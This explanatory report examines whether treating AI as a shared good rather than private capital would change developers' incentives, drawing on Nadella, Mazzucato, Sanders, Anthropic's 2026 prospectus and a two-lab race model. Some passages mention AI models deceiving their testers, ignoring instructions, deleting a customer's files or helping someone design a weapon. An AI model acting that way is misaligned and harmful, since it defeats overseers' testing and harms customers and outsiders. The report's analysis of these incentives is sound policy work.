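# Can treating AI as a shared good instead of private capital change the incentives of companies and states?

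## What does it mean to treat AI as capital or as a shared ecosystem?

A small number of organisations build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of the day, known as "frontier" models. These "frontier developers", such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, train large models on vast collections of human writing, images and code, then sell access to them. Governments want the same models for economic and military strength.

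Debates over how to govern AI draw on two views of what it is. On the capital view, AI is an asset, like a factory or a patent, meant to bring its owner returns or advantage. On the shared view, AI is a system that many people help build, that many depend on, and that could harm all of them, so those who run it have obligations to everyone. Few people hold either view in a pure form, and executives often describe AI in terms of one while running their companies according to the other.

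The difference between the two views matters in practice if moving from one to the other would change anyone's incentives. An incentive is anything that makes one choice more advantageous than another for the person or organization making it, whether the advantage is financial, political, reputational or legal. A company that would win a large contract by releasing a model in March, but lose it by spending until May on safety tests, has an incentive to skip the tests, whatever its executives believe about AI.

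### Nadella's frontier ecosystem

In June 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, an essay that draws on both views. OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing stock-market listings that could be the largest in history, according to Mint's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella issues stark warning on future of business*. Nadella fears that a few model makers will absorb the expertise of every company that uses their products and turn it into a cheap commodity. He compares this to the first phase of globalisation, when outsourcing emptied out industrial economies while national output figures looked fine. He doubts that a repeat would be politically acceptable, writing that there is "no societal permission" for it. He wants "a frontier ecosystem, not just a frontier model", with value flowing to every company, industry and country.

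Under the plan, each firm builds up two stocks. Human capital is the knowledge, judgement and relationships of its people. "Token capital" is the AI capability that the firm "builds and owns" (a token is the small unit of text that models process and vendors bill for). A firm turns its workflows into AI systems, tests them privately against the results it cares about, and trains them on records of its own work, so that each use improves the next. Under Nadella's test, a firm controls this loop if it can replace the underlying general-purpose model with a competing one and keep what the system has learnt.

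Nadella's plan is an odd way to share AI, because it spreads private property. He calls the loop "the new IP of the firm" and recommends it partly because rivals will find it hard to copy. He still treats AI as capital, but wants more companies to own it. Workers benefit through their employers, as their expertise is amplified, but the plan gives them no claim on the systems that learnt from their work. The education writer Stephen Downes objected that the "people" in this account are the owners of companies, and that everyone else is treated as human capital, held alongside token capital.

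Microsoft has a clear interest in such an ecosystem because it sells the cloud services and governance tools on which the ecosystem would run, as Financial Express' *In Satya Nadella's AI playbook, humans are equally important as token capital* observed. On 2 July Microsoft turned the idea into a $2.5 billion business, Microsoft Frontier Company, which places 6,000 engineers and industry experts with customers. The announcement cited Nadella's line about societal permission. *Microsoft's Frontier push aims to turn AI spending into measurable returns* (Estrada, 2026) reported that Microsoft expects the next wave of corporate AI spending to come once customers can show a return on it. An analyst quoted by Directions on Microsoft (2026) warned customers that an embedded engineer amounts to "Microsoft's roadmap being installed as your architecture".

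Nadella's argument serves his own interests, but customers who can switch models do have real bargaining power over model makers, which checks one kind of concentration. He does not mention safety, though, or harm to anyone outside the firms that do the sharing. Easy switching would limit what model makers can charge, but each would still be under pressure to have the best model first, and that pressure might well increase.

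### Mazzucato's common good

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, uses the word "ecosystem" for something quite different. In an early 2025 Gulf News article, *Fight to reclaim AI for the public good*, she called for a "decentralised innovation ecosystem that serves the public good". She counts Microsoft among the gatekeepers, arguing that even if AI cost nothing to build, people would still need the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google to run it.

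Mazzucato and Fausto Gernone made the fuller case in Project Syndicate in April 2024. They argue that the direction a technology takes depends on who shapes its market early on. Large private companies now do most to shape AI, and they have an incentive to extract rents, which means earning money more from controlling something others need than from making anything new. Mazzucato and Gernone cite Google and Amazon as the precedent. Both used their position between buyers and sellers to charge ever larger fees for visibility, and the quality of what users saw declined. AI companies could do the same to the writers and artists whose work their models draw on.

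On this account, taxing or regulating afterwards comes too late, so the state should set terms beforehand by attaching conditions to public money. The conditions would be goals that businesses must answer for, labour and environmental standards, openness, and a share of the profits for the public. Mazzucato and Gernone point to the internet, whose publicly funded designers built it to treat all content equally, and to GPS, whose civilian signal the US government deliberately degraded until the Clinton administration ended the practice. They contrast these with the telephone, which was a regulated private monopoly. In 1955, AT&T persuaded the regulator to ban a device that reduced noise on receivers.

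Unlike Nadella's plan, this one changes payoffs directly, since a company that must meet a goal to keep its funding has a reason to meet it. But the internet and GPS are only loose precedents for AI. Public money built both, so the state could set the terms, while frontier developers raise most of their money from private investors, which gives governments fewer chances to attach conditions. Mazzucato's complaint is also mainly about who gets the money, and a company could share its profits generously and still release a dangerous model.

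A review of Mazzucato's *The Common Good Economy* (2026) in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* argues that a company or government could adopt all her language about purpose and shared value without giving up any control. Mazzucato warns of "common good washing", but according to the review, she says little about how to prevent it or why governments so rarely use the tools she recommends.

### Who made the models?

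Another argument for the shared view starts from the training data. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a June 2026 article in the *New York Times*, US senator Bernie Sanders wrote that AI rests on books, songs, code and conversations that people produced over generations, mostly without giving permission or being paid. He quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that companies trained their models on the "learnings of humanity". Sanders argued that because a public resource generates the wealth, the public should share in it, as Norwegians and Alaskans share in their oil revenue.

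The premise is hard to dispute. The people who supplied the raw text are only part of it: Taylor, Kehler and colleagues (2025), in *Three principles for growing an AI ecosystem that works for people*, add those who rate models' answers during training and the users whose habits guide later tuning. (They too want an "ecosystem", in their case one of small local models in which communities hold a stake.)

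The argument can fail at the step from contribution to ownership. Training a model on a novel does not use it up the way burning uses up oil, and every author learnt from earlier authors without owing them a dividend. A defender of Sanders's position therefore needs a further reason, such as that contributors did not consent or that the model may take away their living. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), which calculates when AI profits could pay for a universal basic income, openly treats the ownership claim as a moral premise that equations cannot establish.

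It also matters who counts as the public. If the resource is the knowledge of humanity, a fund that pays only Americans sends most of the contributors nothing. The same paper makes this point about any country that hosts a leading AI company. The argument also bears on money far more than on danger, because someone who never wrote anything that ended up in a training set has a weak claim to royalties but as strong a claim as anyone else not to be harmed.

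### Profits, access and risk

The word "shared" covers several things. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found AI companies using "democratisation" for four aims: wider use, wider participation in development, wider distribution of profits and wider influence over decisions. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, distinguishes between sharing resources, access and profits among countries. For incentives, the useful division is between shared profits, shared access and shared risk, and a policy can deliver any one without the other two.

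Seger and colleagues describe a proposal for sharing profits called the Windfall Clause. A company that signs it promises to give away part of its earnings in any year when they exceed some large fraction of the world's economic output, such as 1%. The company could still keep its model entirely closed and take whatever risks it liked before its earnings reached that level.

People can gain access to an AI model without gaining a share of the profits. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers learned in training, which are needed to run it) only to approved researchers. Someone leaked them within about a week. Anyone with the hardware could then use the model, but the leak gave nobody outside Meta a share of the company's earnings. Meta also had no way to take the model back from a user who meant harm.

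Risk differs from both in that people already share it, whether or not anyone decided they should. Economists call damage an external harm when it falls on people who neither made the decision nor are paid for it. If a company sells a voice-cloning tool and a fraudster uses it to impersonate someone's daughter, the parent who loses money had no part in the sale. A policy of sharing risk makes those who create the danger answer to those who live with it, and this may require restricting access. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which few people need and a malicious user could use to find toxins. Letting only licensed specialists run the tool, while making the medicines available to everybody, would lower the risk without paying anyone a dividend.

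### Public goods, commons and private goods

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the holder can exclude people. Different parts of AI fall into different categories.

| Part of AI | Does use leave less for others? | Can the holder shut others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety knowledge | No | No | Public good |
| Public trust; the supply of open data | Yes, with overuse | Not easily | Commons |
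| A closed model behind a subscription | Hardly | Yes | Club good |
| Computing time | Yes | Yes | Private good |

A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can easily be shut out. A published method for catching a model that deceives its testers is a public good because every developer can apply it, including those who paid nothing toward it. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods for this reason. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue that a company investing in safety bears the costs while everyone shares the benefits, so each company is tempted to wait for others to do the work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety research is also undersupplied because it tends to need heavy spending before it produces results. Scientists who met in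 Venice in 2024 asked governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

Safety knowledge becomes a public good only when it is published, and a developer may have a reason to withhold it. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety work also makes models more capable, so publishing it can give an advantage to a competitor or a hostile state. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares some other safety advances to the aviation safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange, since they give little competitive edge and benefit everyone. How much rivals can share depends a good deal on how much safety work is of this second kind, which nobody has measured.

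A commons is a resource that many people use and that overuse can damage. Its users may or may not manage to govern it, a problem the political economist Elinor Ostrom spent her career studying. Public trust in AI fits this definition because every AI company relies on it and none owns it, so a serious accident at one developer would make customers and legislators warier of the rest. Nadella's "societal permission" is a commons in this sense, though he does not use the term. Open data fits less neatly, since copying a web page leaves the page intact. But if chatbots answer questions so well that readers stop visiting the sites that supplied the answers, fewer people will have reason to write new pages, and the supply of open data will shrink.

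Computing time is a private good, because a chip hour used for one company's training run is unavailable to anyone else, and the chip's owner can turn customers away. This limits what open release can achieve, since a model with free weights still needs private chips to run on. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an open licence does not by itself put a system within people's reach, because data, computing power and expertise remain in few hands. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body that certifies open software and data, had 241 entries on its register at the start of 2026. In the study's foreword, the rector of the United Nations University wrote that no AI system had yet won formal recognition.

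### The right to be paid and the right to decide

Ownership also combines different rights. Cash-flow rights entitle the holder to a share of a company's profits and value. Control rights let the holder help decide what the company does, mainly by electing and removing its directors. An ordinary share carries both, but lawyers can separate them. A citizen who received a yearly cheque from an AI company but had no vote would hold only cash-flow rights, and would have no power as an owner to delay a release they thought reckless.

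OpenAI has suggested a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth. Sanders quotes the suggestion in support of his own plan, but the passage he quotes does not give citizens a say in decisions. His bill would give the public both a stake and a say, with a 5% annual dividend and a public commission that votes the shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Mazzucato's "reward sharing" could mean a financial stake, a say in decisions or neither. Her reviewer noted that it is compatible with a year-end bonus, a public equity stake, a more progressive tax or outright social ownership.

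### From a view to conduct

The view that AI is a shared ecosystem can affect decisions about training runs and releases in four ways. It can change what decision-makers want, as when a chief executive accepts a smaller market share because they would feel guilty about an accident. It can change what they expect rivals to do, since a company that believes its competitors will also wait for test results has less to lose by waiting. Founders or legislators who hold this view can change who controls a company by giving trustees or a public body the power to choose its directors. Voters who hold it can support laws that make harm expensive through fines, liability or licences, so that caution may be cheaper even for a company that treats AI purely as capital.

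The following sections test each of these against the theory and the record. The options are not equally credible at the outset. A chief executive can easily announce a change of heart, and a competitor has little means of checking it, whereas a new board or statute leaves documents that outsiders can read and sometimes enforce.

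## What pushes AI companies toward revenue and speed?

Each of those four routes would have to work against pressures that frontier developers already face, most of which come from the cost of building models. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing. At least $5.9 billion of that went to training, research and its own use of its models, and less than a third went to answering customers' requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

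These figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so these figures are more reliable than those other AI start-ups have informally disclosed to the press.

Selling access to a finished model is a good business. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after marketing and partners' fees as well. It lost money because it was building the next models, and stopping would have risked losing business to competitors. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile written for investors, many companies use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and shift work between them whenever a new release changes which is better.

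### Outside money

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, in 2021. By 30 September 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Private investors who put in this much money want a way to turn their stakes into cash. Fortune (2025) observed that a company of Anthropic's size finds it hard to keep asking venture capital firms for billions without the prospect of an "exit".

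In November, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and listed on the Nasdaq. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and the company was worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the journalist Andrew Moran. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica*, citing the last amendment, reports that revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October. Buyers were paying about 25 times annual revenue, which makes sense only if they expect revenue to keep growing very fast. If growth disappoints, the share price falls, and the next round of fundraising dilutes the existing owners more.

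Some of the investors are also suppliers. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the offering price. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, rent it computers, build rival models and resell its products. In 2025 Anthropic made 47% of its sales through their cloud platforms, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A supplier that also holds shares earns money whenever Anthropic orders more computing, even if the shares do badly, so it has little reason to urge patience.

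### Contracts that Anthropic must pay

Computing capacity takes a long time to build, so developers order it well before they need it. When Anthropic ran short in the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts at much higher prices. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The obvious remedy is to sign longer contracts for more capacity earlier, which Anthropic has done.

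| Anthropic's position in the November 2026 amendment | US$ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue, January to September 2026 | 33.2 |
| Operating loss, January to September 2026 | 1.3 |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | 131.9 |
| Future revenue that customers have contracted to pay | 13.8 |
| Commitments due in the 12 months after 30 September | 69.8 |
| Commitments due by the end of 2030 | 447.5 |
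| All commitments, running to 2045 | 895.4 |

The operating loss was $5.2 billion in the same months of 2025, so the business has come close to breaking even. Headlines reported a net loss of $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and those notes gained value as the company did.

Nearly all of the $895.4 billion is for computing and infrastructure, and Anthropic could get out of only part of it. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported that in a September draft of the prospectus, when the total was $518 billion, about 80% (roughly $414 billion) was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. That share may not hold for the larger November total, because terms vary by supplier. Anthropic wrote of its Google contract that "If our actual spend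 falls short, we must pay Google the difference", but it could cancel most of its agreement with Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, at 90 days' notice. The November total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under contracts with no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

Anthropic has enough cash to pay the next year's bills almost twice over, not counting the money it raised by listing its shares. It could delay a new model for three months and still pay everyone, especially since its existing models would keep earning money. The strain comes after the first year's $69.8 billion is paid, when about $378 billion falls due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. That is over 40% more than the company's annual revenue at October's pace, and it excludes wages, marketing and any contracts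 Anthropic has yet to sign.

Customers have made no matching promise. Usage charges, which rise and fall with the amount of work customers send, brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Many customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending "at any time and for any reason", according to the prospectus, as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue, though none supplied more than 10%. Some buyers already doubt that AI is worth what they pay for it. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40% reported cost savings from AI below 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

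A company whose costs are fixed for a decade or more but whose income could shrink within a month has a strong reason to keep its models ahead of the competition.

### OpenAI, Google and the mood of investors

OpenAI's finances are weaker. Its revenue rose by about half between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $10 billion, but its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. It has also cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers from Anthropic. Only about 8.5% of weekly ChatGPT users pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and this year the company began showing ads to some of the rest. It plans to go public in 2027, and until then it depends on private investors who can compare its results with a listed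 rival's every quarter.

Google is under less financial strain because it can draw on profits from search and advertising and designs its own AI chips, but it is still spending heavily. SemiAnalysis' *The great AI silicon shortage* reports that forecasts of Google's capital spending for 2026 roughly doubled, the largest revision among the big cloud companies. Google also stands to profit from a competitor's growth, since Anthropic is due to pay it at least $121.3 billion for hosting. Google's conduct suggests that debt and impatient investors don't fully explain the pace of AI development, because Google has neither problem and is hurrying too.

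Investors became more demanding in the autumn. By the time Anthropic listed, the rally in AI shares had slowed and chip makers' shares had weakened. Moran said investors were worried about high capital spending and weaker demand, and wanted to see returns. Debt was another worry, because AI companies and their partners had borrowed heavily to expand. Some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion after the company gave them details of its finances, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

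Anthropic's shares nevertheless opened at $111.50, a third above the offering price. Investors evidently still wanted to invest in AI, but they were distinguishing companies whose revenue was catching up with their computing bills from companies that could only promise it would. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investment manager quoted by Moran, thought the market was moving on from "investment in compute at any cost". This makes revenue more urgent for developers than it was in 2023, when a strong research team could raise money with almost no sales.

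### Shares held by staff

Employees also own shares in AI companies. In October 2025 OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of their shares at a valuation of $500 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion* (2025). In February 2026 Anthropic arranged for current and former employees to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of theirs at a valuation of about $350 billion. Nine months later its market valuation was nearly six times that. Each share rose by less because Anthropic had since issued more, but employees who kept their shares still did much better than those who sold.

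AI companies pay in shares partly because they compete for a small number of researchers. Shares attract these researchers only while they expect the price to rise. A company that fell behind would therefore lose revenue and then staff, who would leave for a developer with better prospects, and their departure would slow it further. Shares also give staff a personal financial stake in each release date, so a safety researcher who argues for a delay is arguing for something that could slightly reduce their own and their colleagues' savings. Anthropic's employees will have this stake for some time, because the listing agreement frees insiders' shares for sale on as many as 23 separate dates or events rather than all at once.

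Anthropic's founders hold the most shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has 245 million and each of the other six co-founders has more than 200 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026). At the offering price, Amodei's holding was worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged 80% of their stakes to philanthropic causes, and Anthropic matches donations by its staff, which cost it $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026. These pledges weaken the motive of personal enrichment, but they do less to weaken the motive to raise the share price, because a founder who plans to give away $16 billion can, in their own view, do more good with $30 billion.

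Some staff choose a company for its reputation on safety. *The State of AI* reports that a researcher named Coxon joined Anthropic for that reason and later told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company divided between "IPO hopefuls" and effective altruists, members of a charitable movement that has long worried about AI catastrophe. Nolan also describes it as at odds with safety campaigners who once supported it. A reputation for caution therefore helps a company recruit, and the company could lose that advantage by racing. There is no good measure of how many researchers would leave over racing, or over a falling share price.

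### Is "short-term" the right word?

Critics often blame corporate carelessness on short-termism, the habit of giving up larger gains later for smaller ones now. The best-known evidence is *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), a survey by the finance scholars John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal of more than 400 financial executives, mostly at listed American companies. Some 78% said they would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth. To hit an earnings target, about 80% would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company a little value.

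The executives said what they would do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they did. But people seldom exaggerate their willingness to damage their own companies, so the true figures may well be at least as high.

AI developers have not behaved like this. They have run losses to fund research instead of cutting it to reach a profit, and their investors have accepted those losses for years. Anthropic's operating loss exceeded $8 billion in 2025, on revenue of less than $5 billion, and investors responded by giving it more money at a higher valuation. It has told shareholders to expect no dividends in the foreseeable future. It also cut prices in the hope that cheaper models would bring in more work, which it estimates lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

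Investors do punish companies for losing ground. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, blamed the slowdown largely on a period when OpenAI's models compared well with Anthropic's. He also mentions a claim that customers use less AI over the summer. The shortage of computing power could explain some of it as well. The 47% growth counted as a disappointment, though almost any other company would be delighted with it.

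The main pressure is therefore for speed and market position, and calling it "short-term" is misleading. This affects the choice of remedy, because reformers who worry about quarterly earnings usually want patient shareholders, such as pension funds that hold for decades. But patient shareholders who believe that the leading AI company will dominate the economy in 2040 have good reason to want their company in the lead now, and to accept large losses on the way. Anthropic's strategy fits this pattern. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, the plan centers on "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The next section uses the theory of races to explain why one company cannot simply opt out.

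Graham and his colleagues' findings may matter more now that Anthropic must report its earnings every quarter and OpenAI expects to follow. Anthropic's directors have some legal room to disappoint investors because the company is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. The founders' special share also means that outside shareholders cannot vote them out. But neither arrangement supports the share price, on which staff pay and future fundraising depend.

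Safety work is the kind of spending that the surveyed executives said they would trim, since it costs money now and its benefits are distant and hard to see. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that Anthropic's September draft called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said the company had to divide limited funds between safety, computing and expensive staff. Anthropic has also said that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. That week was before the listing, and it would take several years of comparable figures to see whether quarterly reporting reduces that share.

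### Does safety sell?

Anthropic's founders dispute that safety and profit conflict. They argue that a developer has to build powerful models to learn how to make them safe, and that sales pay for the work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* calls this the central paradox of the prospectus, because more powerful models are also more likely to act in dangerous ways. At a Wired event in December 2025, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said she expected the market to reward safe AI, and compared publishing a model's weaknesses to a carmaker publishing its crash tests.

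Commercial incentives can support safety. A bank will not put a model in charge of customers' accounts if it invents figures or ignores instructions, and research that makes models follow instructions also makes them safer. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses and has built its brand on trust, took in $17 billion in the third quarter, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. But the Wall Street Journal, as reported by PYMNTS, attributed the lead partly to Claude Code, a tool that writes software. Because Anthropic had both the more cautious reputation and the better coding tool, we can't tell from its success which one customers were paying for.

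In the spring of 2026, outages and usage limits drove some of Anthropic's business clients to its competitors, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product. These buyers wanted a supplier that stayed online and didn't compete with them. No comparable account has emerged of large customers leaving a developer over thin safety testing.

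The market can be expected to reward the part of AI safety that protects the customer and to neglect the part that protects everyone else. Drivers buy safe cars because they could be hurt in a crash. Similarly, a company that buys an AI model suffers if the model deletes its files. But if the same model helps a stranger design a weapon, the damage falls on other people, and the customer has no more reason than the developer to pay to prevent it. Buyers also cannot see this harm coming, whereas they notice an outage within minutes.

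Anthropic's prospectus supports this. The company told investors that the returns on safety were unclear, and it would have wanted them to know if it had found safety profitable. This is not conclusive, because lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus to emphasize what could go wrong.

Anthropic disclosed that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, more than its whole operating loss for the period. The estimate is only a rough guide to how much revenue caution could cost, since some of the violations were no doubt commercial ones with no bearing on safety. While demand exceeds the available computing, Anthropic can remove such customers cheaply because others are waiting for the capacity. Once the capacity it has ordered arrives, it may be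 paying for spare computing, and each customer it turns away will then cost it money.

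## Why can one cautious company not change the outcome alone?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but doubted that anyone could reach "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and examines why two companies that would both rather slow down might fail to do so. A small example with invented numbers shows much of the reason.

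### Two labs and one choice

Two AI labs compete for the same customers, and each chooses either Careful, finishing its safety tests before release, or Fast, skipping some of them. If both make the same choice, they split the market and earn 50 each. If only one goes Fast, it reaches customers first and earns 80, while the other earns 20. Each lab that goes Fast also causes an expected harm of 50 to people outside both labs. Expected harm is the size of the damage multiplied by its probability, so a 5% chance of damage worth 1,000 counts as 50.

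| | Lab B is Careful | Lab B goes Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is Careful** | A earns 50, B earns 50, outsiders lose 0 | A earns 20, B earns 80, outsiders lose 50 |
| **Lab A goes Fast** | A earns 80, B earns 20, outsiders lose 50 | A earns 50, B earns 50, outsiders lose 100 |

Suppose labs A and B each care only about their own profit. If B is Careful, A can raise its profit from 50 to 80 by going Fast. If B goes Fast, A can raise its profit from 20 to 50 by doing the same. A therefore gains 30 by going Fast, whatever B does. B has the same incentive, so both go Fast. Each then earns 50, the same as if both had been Careful, but outsiders bear a harm of 100.

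The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists such external harm among the market failures that make AI hard to manage. The report adds that companies have less reason to prevent harm that arrives late or is hard to trace to its source. Countries face the same pressure to put speed before safety, according to the report, and may hesitate to adopt safety measures that they think others are ignoring.

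### How much would a lab have to care?

Now suppose that a lab adopts the shared view and starts to count the harm it does to outsiders. Let w be the weight it gives to that harm, from 0 (it ignores the harm) to 1 (it minds a loss to a stranger as much as a loss of its own). Suppose also that the lab holds a share k of its rival's profit, on top of all its own. Going Fast then has three effects on the lab's reckoning. It adds 30 to the lab's profit. It takes 30 from the rival, which costs the lab 30k through its stake. And it does harm of 50, which the lab counts as 50w. The lab therefore chooses Careful when

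50w > 30(1 − k).

The lab's concern for outsiders (w) must exceed 0.6 if it has no stake in the rival (k = 0), and 0.3 if it has a half share (k = 0.5). With a full share, any concern for outsiders is enough, because the lab gains nothing by taking customers from a company whose profits it receives.

The weight w can come from legal liability as well as from concern about harm. A lab that expects courts to make it pay 60% of the damage has the same incentive to be careful as a lab whose founders give the damage a weight of 60%. Similarly, k can come from a shared investor as well as from one lab buying into another. An investor with equal stakes in both labs is in the position of k = 1, as a public fund holding shares in several labs would be.

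Suppose lab A changes its view and its w rises to 0.7, while its rival B's stays at 0. A now chooses Careful, because going Fast would raise its profit by 30 but cause harm that it counts as 35. B still goes Fast. Outside harm halves from 100 to 50, but A earns 20 instead of 50, and B earns 80.

A has therefore achieved something, and by its own values the trade was worth making. But the 30 that A gave up has gone to the lab that is still causing harm. With 20 to spend on its next model, A will struggle to keep up with a lab that has 80, and if A drops out of the market, its restraint ends too.

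The example may also overstate how much harm A can prevent, because it assumes that B does the same harm however many customers it has. If a Fast lab instead does one unit of harm for each unit of profit, two Fast labs still do harm of 50 each. But if A turns Careful, B earns 80 and does harm of 80, so A gives up 30 in profit to prevent only 20 in harm. That isn't worthwhile for A at any weight up to 1. If B were Careful, however, A would do harm of 80 by going Fast, so A would stay Careful if its w were above 0.375. Two labs that each give outside harm a weight of 0.5 could therefore end up both Careful or both Fast, depending on what each expects the other to do.

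### When speed also brings in new money

So far, speed has only moved profit from one lab to the other. A better model released sooner can also win customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. Return to the original numbers, with a fixed harm of 50, and let each Fast choice add 40 to that lab's own profit. A lone Fast lab now earns 120 against 20, two Fast labs earn 90 each, and two Careful labs still earn 50 each. Going Fast raises a lab's own profit by 70 and still takes 30 from its rival, so the lab chooses Careful when

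50w > 70 − 30k.

| Share held in the rival's profit (k) | Weight on outside harm needed if speed only moves profit | Weight needed if speed also adds 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.6 | above 1.4 |
| 0.5 | above 0.3 | above 1.1 |
| 1 | above 0 | above 0.8 |

A lab with no stake in its rival would go Fast even if its directors gave strangers' losses the same weight as their own (w = 1). Each Fast choice creates 40 of new profit and does 50 of harm, a net loss overall. But the lab also takes 30 of profit from its rival, so its private gain is 70, which exceeds the harm. Even at w = 1, the lab would choose Careful only if it had a stake of more than two thirds in its rival.

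Changing who owns the labs is not enough alone either. A single owner who ignored outsiders would choose Fast for both labs and collect 180 instead of 100. Shared ownership removes the motive to take a rival's customers, while concern for outsiders, or a law with the same effect, counters the motive to profit from harming them. When speed brings in new money, both motives are present, and each remedy addresses only one of them.

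This also affects whether the labs could agree to hold back. If speed only moves profit from one lab to the other, two purely selfish labs lose nothing by both being Careful, and they would sign an agreement if each could stop the other from cheating. If speed also adds 40, each lab would give up 40 by keeping the agreement, so neither would want it even if cheating were impossible.

The harder version is probably closer to the AI industry in 2026. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues both rose steeply in the third quarter, so the two were not merely taking customers from each other. But nobody knows how much of that growth came from haste. Some came from better models and more computing power, which a careful developer could also have.

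The example makes other simplifying assumptions too. There are only two labs, equally strong, and both know the size of the harm. Each lab chooses once and cannot respond to its rival's choice. Customers do not reward care. Most importantly, the harm falls entirely on outsiders, whereas a large enough disaster would ruin the labs as well. Economists have built models that relax several of these assumptions, and some give more hopeful results.

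### Races in which the racers are also at risk

The formal study of AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, developers compete to finish first and choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Each developer chooses only once, so, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, the model leaves out whether rivals can observe and respond to each other.

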